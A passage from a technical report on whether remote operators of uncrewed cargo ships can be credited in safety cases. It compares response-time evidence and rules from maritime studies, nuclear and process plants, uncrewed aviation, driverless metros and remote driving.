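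Operators need minutes to respond, and displays can save only part of that time, so some researchers want the ship to act in the meantime. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes that the software choose one cautious manoeuvre after the alert, or do nothing if no option seems suitable. The operator can override it immediately. If the example ship slowed down or turned away while the operator was still studying the chart, the safety case could allow for a slower operator. It would then need evidence that the manoeuvre is cautious in the circumstances, because stopping in front of a ferry, for example, would increase the danger.

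### Experience at sea

Researchers disagree about how much experience at sea a remote operator needs. In *Monitoring of One Vessel*, Kato (2026) reports an experiment with 16 certified deck officers, including nine captains and one pilot, in a Japanese ROC simulator. Working in pairs, they monitored a container ship, took evasive action and tried steering with a communication delay. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how necessary various skills were and suggested others.

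They rated every proposed skill as necessary and emphasised experience on board. Kato concludes that operators who monitor a ship and those who decide on manoeuvres all need experience at sea, and that the second group may need more than five years.

This is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence for it is weak. The participants were all seafarers with at least a year of service after getting their certificates, and people generally think their own experience matters. The experiment had no novices for comparison, so it could not show what experience adds. It also assumed daylight, at least ten miles of visibility, winds of no more than 5 metres per second and a certified person on board with ultimate responsibility. The example ship has nobody on board and may sail in winds three times as strong.

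The NTNU experiment did include people from outside shipping, and the gamers performed about as well as the navigators. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Veitch and colleagues measured performance in two short emergencies, where reading a screen quickly probably matters a lot. An experienced officer may do better at tasks the experiment did not cover, such as suspecting that a fishing boat is about to turn because it is hauling its nets. Until someone tests this, owners need much stronger evidence of competence for operators without sea experience, though they still have to show that captains can work from screens.

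*Proposed Competency Requirements and Training Curriculum for RO* (Kondo, 2026) describes how work ashore differs from work on board. Operators have to picture the view from the bridge using a flat display, judge the effect of wind and waves they cannot feel, and recognise when a display has frozen. They should also take evasive action early, because they are less certain of the situation than someone on the bridge.

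The recommendation to act early leaves operators less time to respond. After an alert at four miles, starting the manoeuvre at two miles instead of one cuts that time from 400 seconds to 267. An owner who trains operators to act early should also use the earlier deadline in the safety case.

None of these experiments followed operators for long enough to measure skill loss. On the example ship, operators steer every harbour approach, so they keep some practice in manoeuvring. Only regular simulator exercises would give them practice in stopping a ship whose steering has failed off a lee shore.

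### Trust and willingness to override

When the software proposes a manoeuvre, an operator can fail by accepting a bad one or overriding a good one. An operator who overrides a good manoeuvre with less information than the software has may create a new danger. A safety case therefore needs the rates of both errors.

Ferry crews who already use automatic docking give an idea of how trust develops. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* describes interviews with navigators on two ferries, who felt that their role had shifted from hands-on navigation to backup. Some nicknamed the system Betty and admired how it docked in fog with no visibility, but one also complained that it nagged and did odd things.

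So a crew can trust a system and still be wary of it. This may be healthy, but it makes their behaviour in a particular emergency hard to predict. The designers whom the researchers interviewed saw this work rather differently from the navigators. If designers write the safety case by themselves, it may misdescribe how operators behave.

Measuring over-trust requires software that is sometimes wrong. In an online experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 56 psychology students worked through 40 encounters, 32 of which required a manoeuvre. The decision aid recommended the correct turn in 24 of those 32 and a bad one in the other eight. A student who followed it blindly would have scored 75% on those encounters, which could look like fair performance, so only the responses to the eight bad recommendations distinguish blind trust from good judgement.

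A 45-minute test of students at their own computers cannot show how a captain would perform, but an owner could run the same kind of test with the ROC's own staff. A realistic error rate would be hard to reproduce. People who see the software fail in a quarter of cases soon become suspicious, and will probably override it more readily than operators who have seen it work for a year. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, the owner would need about 800 encounters to include eight errors.

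Explanations might help operators tell good manoeuvres from bad ones. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes a study of contrastive explanations, which compare the software's choice with an alternative the operator might have expected. Four experienced mariners with management-level certificates gave feedback on using these explanations to monitor a collision-avoidance system. The simulated craft was a highly manoeuvrable 8-metre boat in water without grounding hazards, and the software had the exact position of every other vessel. The study therefore could not test whether an explanation would lead operators to accept a route that would hit a vessel the software had missed, such as a kayak. Feedback from four people can help improve a display at this stage, but their preferences are not evidence that operators will reject bad manoeuvres.

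### Several ships per operator

Much of the economic case for an ROC depends on each operator looking after several ships. In MUNIN, one of the first research projects on autonomous ships, each operator was to look after six ships on the open ocean, fewer in complex waters and probably one during mooring, according to Porathe. These were design assumptions, and later experiments have tested fewer ships per operator.

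Murai (2026), in *Multi-vessel Monitoring*, describes an experiment in which a captain monitored four vessels using replayed navigation data while sensors recorded eye movements and heart activity. Where the captain looked depended on how congested the waters were. The captain's mental workload stayed stable, and Murai concludes that operators need experience of the ship and the sea area. Because the data were replayed, the captain could not control the vessels, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a ship needs help.

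The NTNU participants performed worse with three ships than with one. This matters for the safety case because an operator who can comfortably watch four ships may be able to rescue only one at a time.

Simple arithmetic shows how often two ships would need help together. If each of *n* ships asks for help λ times an hour, at random and independently of the others, and an intervention lasts *t* hours, then

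P(another ship calls during an intervention) = 1 − e^(−(n − 1)λt)

Suppose one operator supervises the example ship and five others. Each asks for help 0.2 times an hour, or once every five hours, and each intervention takes 15 minutes. The exponent is 5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25, and the probability is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. The result depends strongly on how long interventions last:

| Ships per operator | 15-minute interventions | 30-minute interventions |
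|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 18% |
| 4 | 14% | 26% |
| 6 | 22% | 39% |
| 10 | 36% | 59% |

An operator overseeing six ships would spend an average of about 18 minutes of every hour on interventions if each took 15 minutes. Although this would leave most of each hour free, an eight-hour watch would include about ten interventions, and another ship would need help during roughly two of them.

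Many of those second calls would get a late response. If one other ship calls, the call is equally likely to come at any point in the 15 minutes. Suppose the call leaves 400 seconds to act and the operator needs 210, so they must turn to the second ship within 190 seconds. If they finish the first intervention before starting the second, they will be free in time only if the call comes in the last 190 seconds of the 15 minutes, which happens 21% of the time. The other 79% of the time, their order comes too late. The operator could instead leave the first ship to help the second, but the first ship might not be safe yet.

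The formula is optimistic. It treats requests for help from different ships as independent, but one fog bank or satellite outage could affect all six ships at once. It also assumes that the operator handles each ship as well as if it were the only one, which the NTNU results contradict. Even a single ship can have several emergencies at once. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) examined a simulated sequence in which a river ferry had a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and a lost connection to shore. A cargo ship with nobody aboard would not have a person overboard or need evacuating, but a fire could still cut its data link.

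A second operator helps even when the number of ships per operator stays the same. Under similar assumptions, if two operators share twelve ships, both are busy for roughly one call in ten, compared with about one in five for a single operator with six. But the second operator still has to understand a ship they may not have been following. Kondo therefore lists two separate skills for operators to learn: setting priorities among ships, and handing over responsibility when several ships leave their operational design domain. The owner should measure response times for the person who receives such a handover, because they may be the slowest to respond.

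### What shore staff may do better

The MASS Code's standard is a conventional ship, whose officers also get tired and bored. Porathe describes seafaring today as industrial work, often with long, boring hours around the clock and very short breaks in port. A remote operator can sleep at home, work shorter watches and hand over to a rested colleague. An engineer may also be in the next room to help with an unfamiliar engine fault.

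An ROC can also plan its operators' workload, whereas a bridge crew has to handle each part of the voyage when it comes, even a busy strait at four in the morning. Porathe suggests mixing port entries and congested passages with quiet ocean crossings during each operator's shift, and sending the ship an estimate of how quickly its operator can respond. The ship could then alert a busy operator earlier than one who is already watching.

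Two of the experiments support a more favourable view of remote supervision. Decision support improved performance in the NTNU experiment, and the navigators in van de Merwe's study understood the automation better when its display showed more information. But officers on conventional ships can use such tools too, so these benefits come more from better equipment than from working ashore.

The strongest evidence would come from giving the same encounters to rested operators in an ROC and to officers near the end of a watch on a bridge simulator, but none of the experiments described here did this. The advantages also depend on how the owner runs the centre. Night shifts tire people on land too, and an owner who uses the ROC to replace six bridge teams with one operator loses most of the benefit.

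### Qualification, manning and watchkeeping under the MASS Code

Chapter 14 of the MASS Code turns some of these assumptions into requirements. Remote operators should be qualified to at least the level that the International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW) requires for their tasks. They need additional training in remote operation, and have to demonstrate that they can do their job. When they join a ship's team, they should familiarise themselves with its equipment, procedures and emergency duties. The gamers in the NTNU experiment would need these qualifications and training before they could work in an ROC, however well they performed.

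A study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) includes minimum competence tables for navigators, engineers and system administrators of remotely controlled ships of at least 30 metres. A senior navigator or a supervisor of several ships needs management-level competence, the level of a ship's senior officers. This is sensible if the supervisor has to decide which of two ships gets help first.

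IMO calls for enough qualified operators to cover all watches with sufficient rest and to respond effectively to emergencies and system failures, but it sets no maximum number of ships per operator. The Code lets the flag State decide whether to treat a remote operations centre as an extension of the bridge, in which case the STCW watchkeeping provisions would apply there.

*MGN 703*, British guidance on remotely operated unmanned vessels, is more specific about fitness for duty. It calls for regular assessment of each operator's performance and makes both the master and the operator responsible for ensuring the operator is rested. An owner could use those assessments as evidence in the safety case, especially if they include response times from real watches.

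Meeting the requirements of chapter 14 still leaves much of the argument to the owner:

| Assumption | What chapter 14 asks for | What the owner still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Enough operators to cover every watch | Someone is at the right console during breaks and evacuations |
| Alert | Tasks that maintain attentiveness; sufficient rest | Operators respond in time late in a quiet night watch |
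| Competent | STCW-level qualification and training in remote operation | Operators can handle this ship's rare failures after months without one |
| Quick to regain awareness | Time to become familiar with the situation before taking over a watch | How long operators take after a sudden alert |
| Willing to override | Demonstrated ability to perform their functions | How often they accept bad manoeuvres and override good ones |
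| Not busy elsewhere | Manning that maintains an effective emergency response | What happens when two ships need help at once |

The third assumption could weaken over time because IMO allows the flag State to count remote operating experience as equivalent to sea service when an operator renews a certificate. This helps ROCs keep staff, but an operator might then work for many years without going to sea. If the safety case relies on ship sense, the owner should arrange regular voyages for operators, preferably on a similar ship and in the same waters.

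## How nuclear and process plants credit operator action

Nuclear and process plants have depended on control-room operators for decades, and both industries have rules for when a safety case may credit an operator's action. Nuclear regulators focus on time, expecting automatic systems to handle the first minutes after a fault and wanting proof that people can handle what follows. Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, limit how much credit a safety case can take for an operator's response to an alarm.

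### The first 30 minutes after a nuclear fault

ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, gives the British rule that "no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes" after a safety system starts. If a fault could cause harm sooner than that, the safety system should start automatically and have enough capacity to run without help, which might require a larger tank of cooling water.

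ONR treats the 30 minutes as a design principle that makes designers provide large enough safety systems, and did not derive it from measurements of how long operators take. The reasoning is that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault, when many alarms sound at once and nobody yet understands the situation. The half-hour gives them time to drop what they were doing, diagnose the fault and plan a response. It does not restart with each new development, but the plant's owner must still show that there is enough time for every later task.

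Regulators disagree about when the operator's 30 minutes begin. ONR counts from when the plant alerts the operator that a safety system is needed, while the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) counts from the initiating event. If a plant took two minutes to detect a fault, the operator would then have 30 minutes under ONR's definition but 28 under WENRA's. The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) moves towards WENRA's definition by counting "from the fault, unless appropriately justified".

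During the half-hour, operators may still start a safety system early or try to restore one that has failed. But the design should prevent them from switching off or turning down a safety system that is responding correctly to a real demand.

The rule covers only design basis analysis, the deliberately cautious study of faults that the plant must withstand. Owners also estimate the plant's overall risk, and ONR wants those estimates to use realistic response times rather than an automatic 30-minute delay. An operator's action after ten minutes might therefore count in the risk estimate but not in the design basis argument.

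In the United States, the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 has a similar purpose. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) specified how much time a reactor design had to allow before the safety analysis could credit an operator's action. These times were minimum values for designers and did not describe how fast operators work, according to a summary of an earlier edition by the standards supplier GlobalSpec. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed 2024), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking time limits on manual actions.

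A shipowner should be wary of using times from these standards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns in its review plan, NRC (2016), that the standard's intervals come from tests with analogue controls and may be inaccurate for digital ones, and an ROC differs from an analogue control room even more than a digital control room does.

### Showing that people can act in time

Some nuclear safety cases credit people with going to a valve or switch and operating it by hand during a fire. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) explains how NRC staff should judge such claims. An action is feasible if someone can complete it in the time available, which a crew can show by succeeding once in three attempts. It is reliable only if different crews can complete it repeatedly, under varying conditions, with a high success rate.

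The demonstration has five steps:

1. **Calculate the time available.** Analysts work out how long the plant can go without the action, allowing for uncertainty about how fast the fire grows and how soon the detectors respond. A cautious analyst might assume that the fire destroys everything in the room at once but that the alarm comes late.
2. **Estimate the time needed.** This includes finding the right procedure, collecting tools, walking to the equipment, operating it and checking that it worked.
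3. **Time a real crew.** At least one established crew, chosen at random, carries out the action with minimum staffing and the usual procedures and equipment.
4. **Compare the two times.** If the crew takes too long, the plant can store tools at the valve, find a shorter route or assign more people. If that is not enough, it has to rely on something else, such as a fire barrier.
5. **Add time for what the trial left out.** In a real fire there might be smoke, a locked door or a stiff handwheel, and some people are slower than others in breathing apparatus.

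The last step is the hardest to quantify. NRC once considered a fixed margin for a rule it later abandoned, and asked a panel of experts to estimate how large the margin should be. Their answers suggested doubling the demonstrated time. NRC describes the exercise as an example of how to think about the margin and does not require a factor of two.

Evaluating these actions can take substantial work, even for one type of event. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one American plant's evaluation under this guidance, is 98 pages long and includes photographs of the equipment that operators have to reach.

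NRC's 2016 review plan extends the approach to manual actions in general. One acceptable margin is the longest time that operators would need to recover from any single credible mistake. If the time available exceeds the time needed by less than 30 minutes, NRC looks more closely and expects people who did not carry out the original analysis to check the estimates using at least two methods.

At an existing plant, every crew then performs the action in a full simulator. The average time must not exceed the estimate, and even the slowest crew's time plus the margin must be shorter than the time available. If no manual action proves workable, the plant should consider automation.

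A manual action that passed every timed trial can still fail if the person assigned to it is busy with something else. Under NUREG-1852, an operator credited with a manual action should have no other duties during the fire, including firefighting. NRC describes a senior operator who led the fire brigade and was called away for a drug test. A fire broke out during the test, and the brigade had no leader for about 30 minutes because the operator believed that leaving would make him unfit for duty. An ROC could make the same mistake by relying on an operator who is also the building's fire warden.

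### Alarm response as a protection layer

Process plants, like nuclear plants, use independent layers of protection. Suppose the level controller on a chemical tank fails and the tank keeps filling. An alarm tells the operator to close the inlet valve. If the operator does nothing, an automatic trip closes a second valve.

Analysts multiply the frequency of the fault by the probability that each layer fails. In an invented example, the controller fails once in ten years, the operator fails to respond one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in a hundred, so the tank overflows about once in 10,000 years. As with the ship's safeguards, this calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently.

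Two standards shape the operator's role in process plants. IEC 61511, an international standard, covers automatic safety systems, and ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, covers alarm management. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm signals a condition that requires a timely response, so a message that calls for no action is not an alarm. The plant documents what each alarm means, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long they have to do it.

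An operator's response to an alarm counts as a protection layer only if the alarm is independent of the fault and of the other layers. If a tank's only level gauge sticks at half full, the controller keeps filling the tank and an alarm connected to the same gauge stays silent. The response also has to be specific and written down. "Close valve 12" is specific enough, but "investigate high level" leaves the operator to decide what to do under pressure.

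There must be enough time for the operator to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem and act, and for the plant to respond. Companies set their own minimums, and ten minutes or more is common. A trained operator must be present whenever the alarm might sound and must be able to distinguish it from other alarms. Regular tests of the alarm and the response keep these assumptions true.

A plant that meets all these conditions can usually claim only that the operator's response fails no more than one time in ten. The limit comes partly from the equipment. Most alarms run through the ordinary control system, which engineers do not design and test as rigorously as a dedicated safety system. IEC 61511 therefore lets a plant claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from a protection layer in that system.

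The operator's reliability would remain uncertain even with better equipment. Showing with 95% confidence that an operator fails less than one time in ten takes 29 tests in a row without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a hundred takes 299. Operators rarely face the most serious alarms, so gathering that much real experience could take decades, and a simulator would not reproduce all the pressure of a real emergency. If a plant needs more protection, adding an automatic trip is usually the better option.

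### The example ship under the nuclear rules

In the earlier example, an alert at four miles gives the ship's operator 400 seconds to deal with an oncoming vessel. The operator is ready to act after 200 seconds, and the order reaches the ship's controls after 210. Under the 30-minute rule in ONR's method, the owner could not normally claim credit for any operator action until 1,800 seconds after the alert. That is more than 20 minutes after the last chance to prevent the collision, so the owner could claim no credit for the operator's response.

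The alert would have to come at about 14.5 miles to give the full half-hour. That would cause many unnecessary alerts, and the radar might still miss small boats. The owner would have to provide an automatic manoeuvre instead, or argue for an exception.

ONR does accept that some operators can act sooner. Its example is a crane driver, who is already controlling the load, faces only a few possible faults and can make all of them safe by stopping the crane. The example ship's operator meets some of ONR's conditions for an exception:

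| Condition | On the example ship |
|---|---|
| The operator is already involved in the task | No. The operator may be busy with something else |
| The signal is clear and unambiguous | Partly. The alert is clear, but the other ship's intentions are not |
| The task needs little or no decision-making | No. The operator has to choose between turning, slowing down and holding course |
| No other demands compete for attention | Only if no other ship needs help |
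| The action is simple | Yes. One order changes the course |
| Information and equipment are immediately available | Only if the operator is at the console and the data are current |
| Feedback shows that the action worked | Yes, if the display shows the ship turning and the passing distance growing |

An operator in the controller role during a harbour approach would be more like the crane driver, because the operator is already steering. But stopping is not always the right response, so the owner would struggle to meet the condition on decision-making.

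The NRC method gives a closer result. If a timed demonstration took 210 seconds, doubling it would give 420, which is over the 400-second limit. An operator already at the console would need 180 seconds, or 360 when doubled, and would pass. Passing would still be weak evidence of reliability, because about 8% of responses take more than twice the median under the spread of response times assumed earlier.

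Allowing time for a single mistake leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose the operator misreads the other ship's course and then needs 160 seconds to reassess, decide again and send a new order. The total is 370 seconds, just within the 400 available. But every crew has to finish in time, and one that took 250 seconds before the correction would need 410. A wrong turn might also bring the ships together faster, reducing the time available.

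### The example ship under the process rules

The process industry's conditions look easier to meet, because they do not rule out a response within minutes:

| Condition | In the 400-second encounter |
|---|---|
| Independent alarm | No, if the owner also credits automatic collision avoidance that uses the same radar and software |
| Written response | Possible for a simple meeting of two ships, but not for every pattern of traffic |
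| Enough time | No, if the company's minimum is ten minutes |
| Trained operator present | Yes, if the roster covers breaks and nobody else needs the operator |

About 10% of operator responses miss the 400-second deadline, so late responses alone would account for a failure probability of one in ten, with no allowance for missed alerts, failed links or bad decisions. If operators also chose the wrong manoeuvre in 5% of the encounters they reached in time, the intervention would fail about 14% of the time, and the owner could not claim even a one-in-ten failure probability.

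An alert at 5.5 miles would give the operator ten minutes to respond and reduce late responses to about 2%. With the same rate of wrong manoeuvres, the intervention would fail about 7% of the time. If the owner also met the other conditions, it could claim a failure rate of 10%, but not 7%, because of the cap.

The same credit gives a ship less protection than a plant. The tank's operator has to act once in ten years, but the example ship might need help with ten encounters a year. A failure rate of one in ten would then mean one failed intervention every year. For automatic safety systems, IEC 61511 similarly sets targets in dangerous failures per hour, instead of failures per demand, when demands come more than once a year. A shipowner who uses the one-in-ten figure therefore has to state how often the ship will need its operator to intervene.

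### Where the comparison fails

Engineers can measure the walk to a valve in a plant, and the distance stays the same unless someone changes the building. They can also list the faults that the plant must withstand and calculate how each develops. The time available to intervene on a ship depends on other traffic, which may create an encounter that nobody studied.

Plants also have people nearby. NUREG-1852 is entirely about people leaving the control room to operate equipment by hand. On the example ship, nobody can reach the rudder, so if an action fails over the data link, nobody can perform it by hand instead.

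Nuclear plants and ships differ most in the state that automatic protection can reach. A reactor can shut down automatically and, with working cooling, remain stable long enough for people to think. A ship that stops can drift ashore or be hit by another vessel. Nuclear designers can give operators more time by specifying a larger water tank, but a shipowner needs sea room or earlier detection, and a narrow channel may not provide either.

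This also explains why the two industries treat override differently. Nuclear operators should not be able to cancel a correct automatic safety action, because shutdown and cooling are nearly always the right response. IMO wants an immediate override of the ship's navigation system, because an automatic turn might be right for one vessel and wrong for another. A shipowner who copied the nuclear rule could leave operators unable to stop a bad manoeuvre, but allowing override means accepting that they will sometimes cancel a good one.

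Like a remote operator, an officer on the bridge of a conventional ship has only minutes to deal with an oncoming vessel, so a strict 30-minute rule would keep most crewed ships out of busy waters. Failing ONR's time rule therefore does not show that a remote operator is worse than an officer on board, which is the comparison that matters under the MASS Code.

ONR accepts that the 30-minute rule may have limited value at simpler facilities, provided the owner justifies leaving it out. Its reasoning about early mistakes applies to ships more readily than the 30-minute figure does, because a remote operator who has just turned to an unfamiliar situation is in much the same position as a reactor operator in the first minutes of a fault. This strengthens the case for the cautious automatic first manoeuvre described earlier.

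### When the safety case becomes paperwork

An owner can complete all this analysis and still be wrong. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years.

Charles Haddon-Cave's independent review, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems finished its part with 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

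The owner of the example ship could easily make the same assumption about people, expecting a master ashore to deal with oncoming ships because experienced masters always have. The owner could then fill the safety case with certificates and training records without ever timing an operator.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lay in how people wrote and used this one. Haddon-Cave proposed shorter safety cases that the organisation's own staff could write and understand, rather than abolishing them. ONR's draft principles similarly state that producing a safety case does not by itself ensure safety, because someone also has to put its requirements into practice. The people directly responsible for safety should own the safety case, which should be open about weaknesses and uncertainty. Readers should be told if artificial intelligence has substantially influenced its content or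 analysis.

SCSC wants organisations to use the case to make decisions, from accepting the first concept to retiring the system. It also warns that claims written before there is evidence can become self-fulfilling unless someone reviews them critically.

The reply is reasonable, but an owner who treats safety as paperwork can treat this advice the same way. That is harder to do with a timed demonstration because the crew can fail it. The NRC tells plants not to rely on a manual action until a demonstration has matched the analysis, and to find another safeguard if the crew cannot complete the action in time. The owner of the example ship should likewise decide, before the first simulator session, which results would mean removing the operator from the safety case.

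## How aviation, rail and road transport justify remote intervention

Unlike reactors, aircraft, trains and cars can keep moving while their operators decide what to do, as ships can. Remote staff already supervise or steer some of these vehicles. How much a safety case relies on those staff to intervene depends largely on how easily the vehicle can stop.

### Uncrewed aircraft

Aviation rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. A remote pilot cannot do this by eye, so a detect-and-avoid system finds nearby traffic with sensors on the aircraft and shows it on a screen on the ground. The US standard for these systems is DO-365, from RTCA, an organisation in which government and industry develop aviation standards together. *A Model of Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Detect and Avoid Maneuver Decisions* (Guendel, Kuffner and Maki, 2017) describes the concept behind the standard's first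 version, in which the system suggests a range of safe headings and altitudes and the pilot decides whether, when and how to manoeuvre.

The pilot has to stay "well clear" of other traffic, a much wider margin than avoiding a collision requires. Two aircraft are no longer well clear if they are on course to pass within 4,000 feet, are within 450 feet vertically, and are about 35 seconds or less from their closest approach. A pilot who responds slightly late therefore loses this separation first and may still have time to prevent a collision.

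The system has three levels of alert. The times are the ones used in the later experiments by Guendel and colleagues:

| Alert | Situation | What the pilot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Another aircraft is close above or below | Avoid climbing or descending towards it |
| Corrective | Loss of well clear within 60 seconds | Agree a manoeuvre with air traffic control, then carry it out |
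| Warning | Loss of well clear within 35 seconds | Manoeuvre immediately and tell air traffic control afterwards |

Flight tests of the standard might cover about a hundred encounters, whereas simulations typically cover millions but need a model of how long the pilot takes to respond. Guendel and colleagues recorded about 4,800 avoidance manoeuvres in three experiments and built a model in which each step of the response has its own random delay. On average, the modelled pilot takes 5 seconds to notice the alert and form a plan, 11 seconds to get approval from air traffic control, and 3 seconds to enter and send the manoeuvre, a total of 19 seconds after a corrective alert. After a warning, the pilot skips the call to air traffic control and takes 8 seconds.

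The averages again hide slow responses. After a warning, the share of modelled responses that take longer than *t* seconds is

P(T > t) = (5e^(−t/5) − 3e^(−t/3)) ÷ 2

If the aircraft needs 15 of the 35 seconds to turn far enough (the 15 is an invented figure), the pilot has 20 seconds to respond, and about 4% of responses come too late for the aircraft to stay well clear.

Pilots in the second experiment took only 3.9 seconds to start coordinating with air traffic control, but Guendel and colleagues kept the longer average of 5 seconds because volunteers who expect other traffic may respond unusually fast. The volunteers also had no real controller to talk to, so they may have started the call while still deciding what to do. The 11 seconds for coordination came from a separate NASA experiment with live radio. A shipowner who times operators in a simulator should make similar corrections.

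In the first experiment, pilots took 8.6 seconds to respond to an aircraft that was climbing or descending and 4.4 seconds to one in level flight, probably because a flat map shows a change of heading more clearly than a change of altitude. The display also seemed to affect which manoeuvre they chose. Earlier research had found that pilots of crewed aircraft generally prefer to climb or descend, but the pilots in the third experiment, most of whom flew crewed aircraft, preferred to turn when they had only a map-like display. Data from officers on a ship's bridge may therefore not reliably predict what the same officers would do ashore.

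Newer systems give the pilot more direct orders when a collision is close. *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) examines one such system, ACAS Xu. Pilots are expected to respond to its first order within 5 seconds and to later ones within 2.5. In earlier trials of an early version, pilots took 2.8 seconds on average to respond to these orders, but some took more than 10. They took 17 seconds to respond to the less urgent guidance, including the call to air traffic control, close to the 19 seconds in the older model.

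Pilots followed 94% of the first orders to turn, but fewer than half of those from the fourth update onwards. The researchers attributed this to the large number of updates. A fast average response does little to support a safety case if the operator stops responding when the advice keeps changing.

Stroeve and colleagues then simulated 72 encounters between two uncrewed aircraft. When both pilots followed the early guidance with a delay of 4.5 seconds, the aircraft lost safe separation in two encounters. Adding 10 seconds for air traffic control raised this to seven. In one encounter, however, the aircraft passed each other with the longer delay, but with the shorter delay they kept turning away and turning back without passing. The early guidance does not coordinate the two aircraft, whereas the collision regulations at sea at least require two ships meeting head-on to turn the same way.

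DO-365 also limits equipment delays. Data may take up to 1 second to reach the ground and up to 0.5 seconds to appear on the traffic display, and an order may take up to 1 second to travel back. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for admitting uncrewed aircraft to shared airspace. *Proposal for a Sample Pilot Response Model*, a NASA briefing, explains that each requirement depends on how much it contributes to the overall safety case. It adds that testing the requirements needs a pilot model accepted by the standards committee, which stops each manufacturer from choosing its own convenient response time.

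### When an aircraft loses its link

A remotely piloted aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its operator plans what the aircraft will do if the control link is lost. Typically it follows a programmed route, circles at a set point in case the link returns, and then flies home or lands. In the United States it also changes its transponder code to 7400, which shows air traffic controllers that the pilot has lost control, so they can keep other traffic away.

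If only the pilot can choose a manoeuvre to avoid nearby aircraft, losing the link removes that protection, even if the aircraft continues on its programmed route. ACAS Xu allows the autopilot to carry out last-moment avoidance orders automatically, and the pilot can override it.

*Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control for Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) describes an aircraft that calculates the best waiting time for a remote pilot's order in the current encounter and updates it as the situation changes. If no order arrives in that time, the onboard system takes over. The response deadline described earlier serves the same purpose on a ship.

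Small drones may have hardly any time to wait for a remote pilot. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) calculates that a drone with cameras has at most 13 to 14 seconds in a head-on encounter with another drone, and uses this to argue for fast onboard avoidance. A remote pilot with the average delay of 19 seconds would respond too late.

Supervising many aircraft also means relying on people to notice changes that raise no alarm. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), six pilots supervised simulated fleets of delivery drones and often took some time to notice a weather update that was already on their screens. A safety case should therefore count the time available to respond from when an operator notices the information, even if the display showed it much earlier.

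### Driverless trains

Metros without drivers have run since the early 1980s. Staff in a control centre watch the whole line, but the signalling system, not the staff, keeps a train from hitting the one in front. It lets each train travel to a certain point only after establishing that the track is clear. A computer on board continually works out whether the train can still stop before that point, and applies the brakes if it gets too close. The train also brakes if it no longer receives valid messages.

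A train therefore brakes when it loses its link, just as it does for a hazard ahead. A metro train at 80 kilometres an hour that brakes at 1 metre per second squared stops in about 22 seconds and 250 metres, on track that the system has already reserved for it. The rails keep it from drifting and the signalling keeps other trains out, so nobody in the control centre has to respond while it stops.

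In Europe, the standard EN 50126 covers how a railway manages reliability and safety throughout a system's life, and EN 50129 covers safety cases for electronic signalling. An EN 50129 safety case defines the system, presents evidence on quality management, safety management and technical safety, refers to the safety cases of the system's parts, and draws a conclusion. An independent assessor examines it before the responsible safety authority accepts the system. At the strictest safety level, a function may have no more than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years. No test of human operators could show that they meet this limit, so railways give such functions to equipment.

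People become more important after the train has stopped. Control-centre staff may have to decide whether it can move again, authorise it to move slowly past failed equipment, cut the power because someone is on the track, or organise an evacuation. They usually have minutes to act, but a wrong decision can remove the protection that stopped the train. EN 50129 deals with this partly through application conditions, rules that the railway must follow for the equipment's safety case to remain valid. For example, a condition might require staff to confirm that the track ahead is empty before they restart a train.

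Stopping also has risks. If a train catches fire in a tunnel, it is usually better to continue to the next station, where passengers can get out. The safety argument for braking is harder to make for main lines than for metros, because main lines have level crossings and the signalling may not detect fallen trees or animals on the track. The argument depends on a closed track as much as on the brakes.

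### Remote driving and remote assistance

A car has no reserved track, and there is little time to intervene. SAE International, an engineering standards body, distinguishes two kinds of remote help. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, while the vehicle drives itself. On the example ship, steering the harbour approach from the ROC resembles remote driving, and approving a route around a fishing fleet resembles remote assistance.

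UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for the developer to write a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, but does not set a human response time or a road test that every vehicle must pass. It also requires independent assessment, and indicators that show whether the claims still hold in service. A developer who relies on remote staff therefore has to defend that reliance like any other claim. Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the important question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination.

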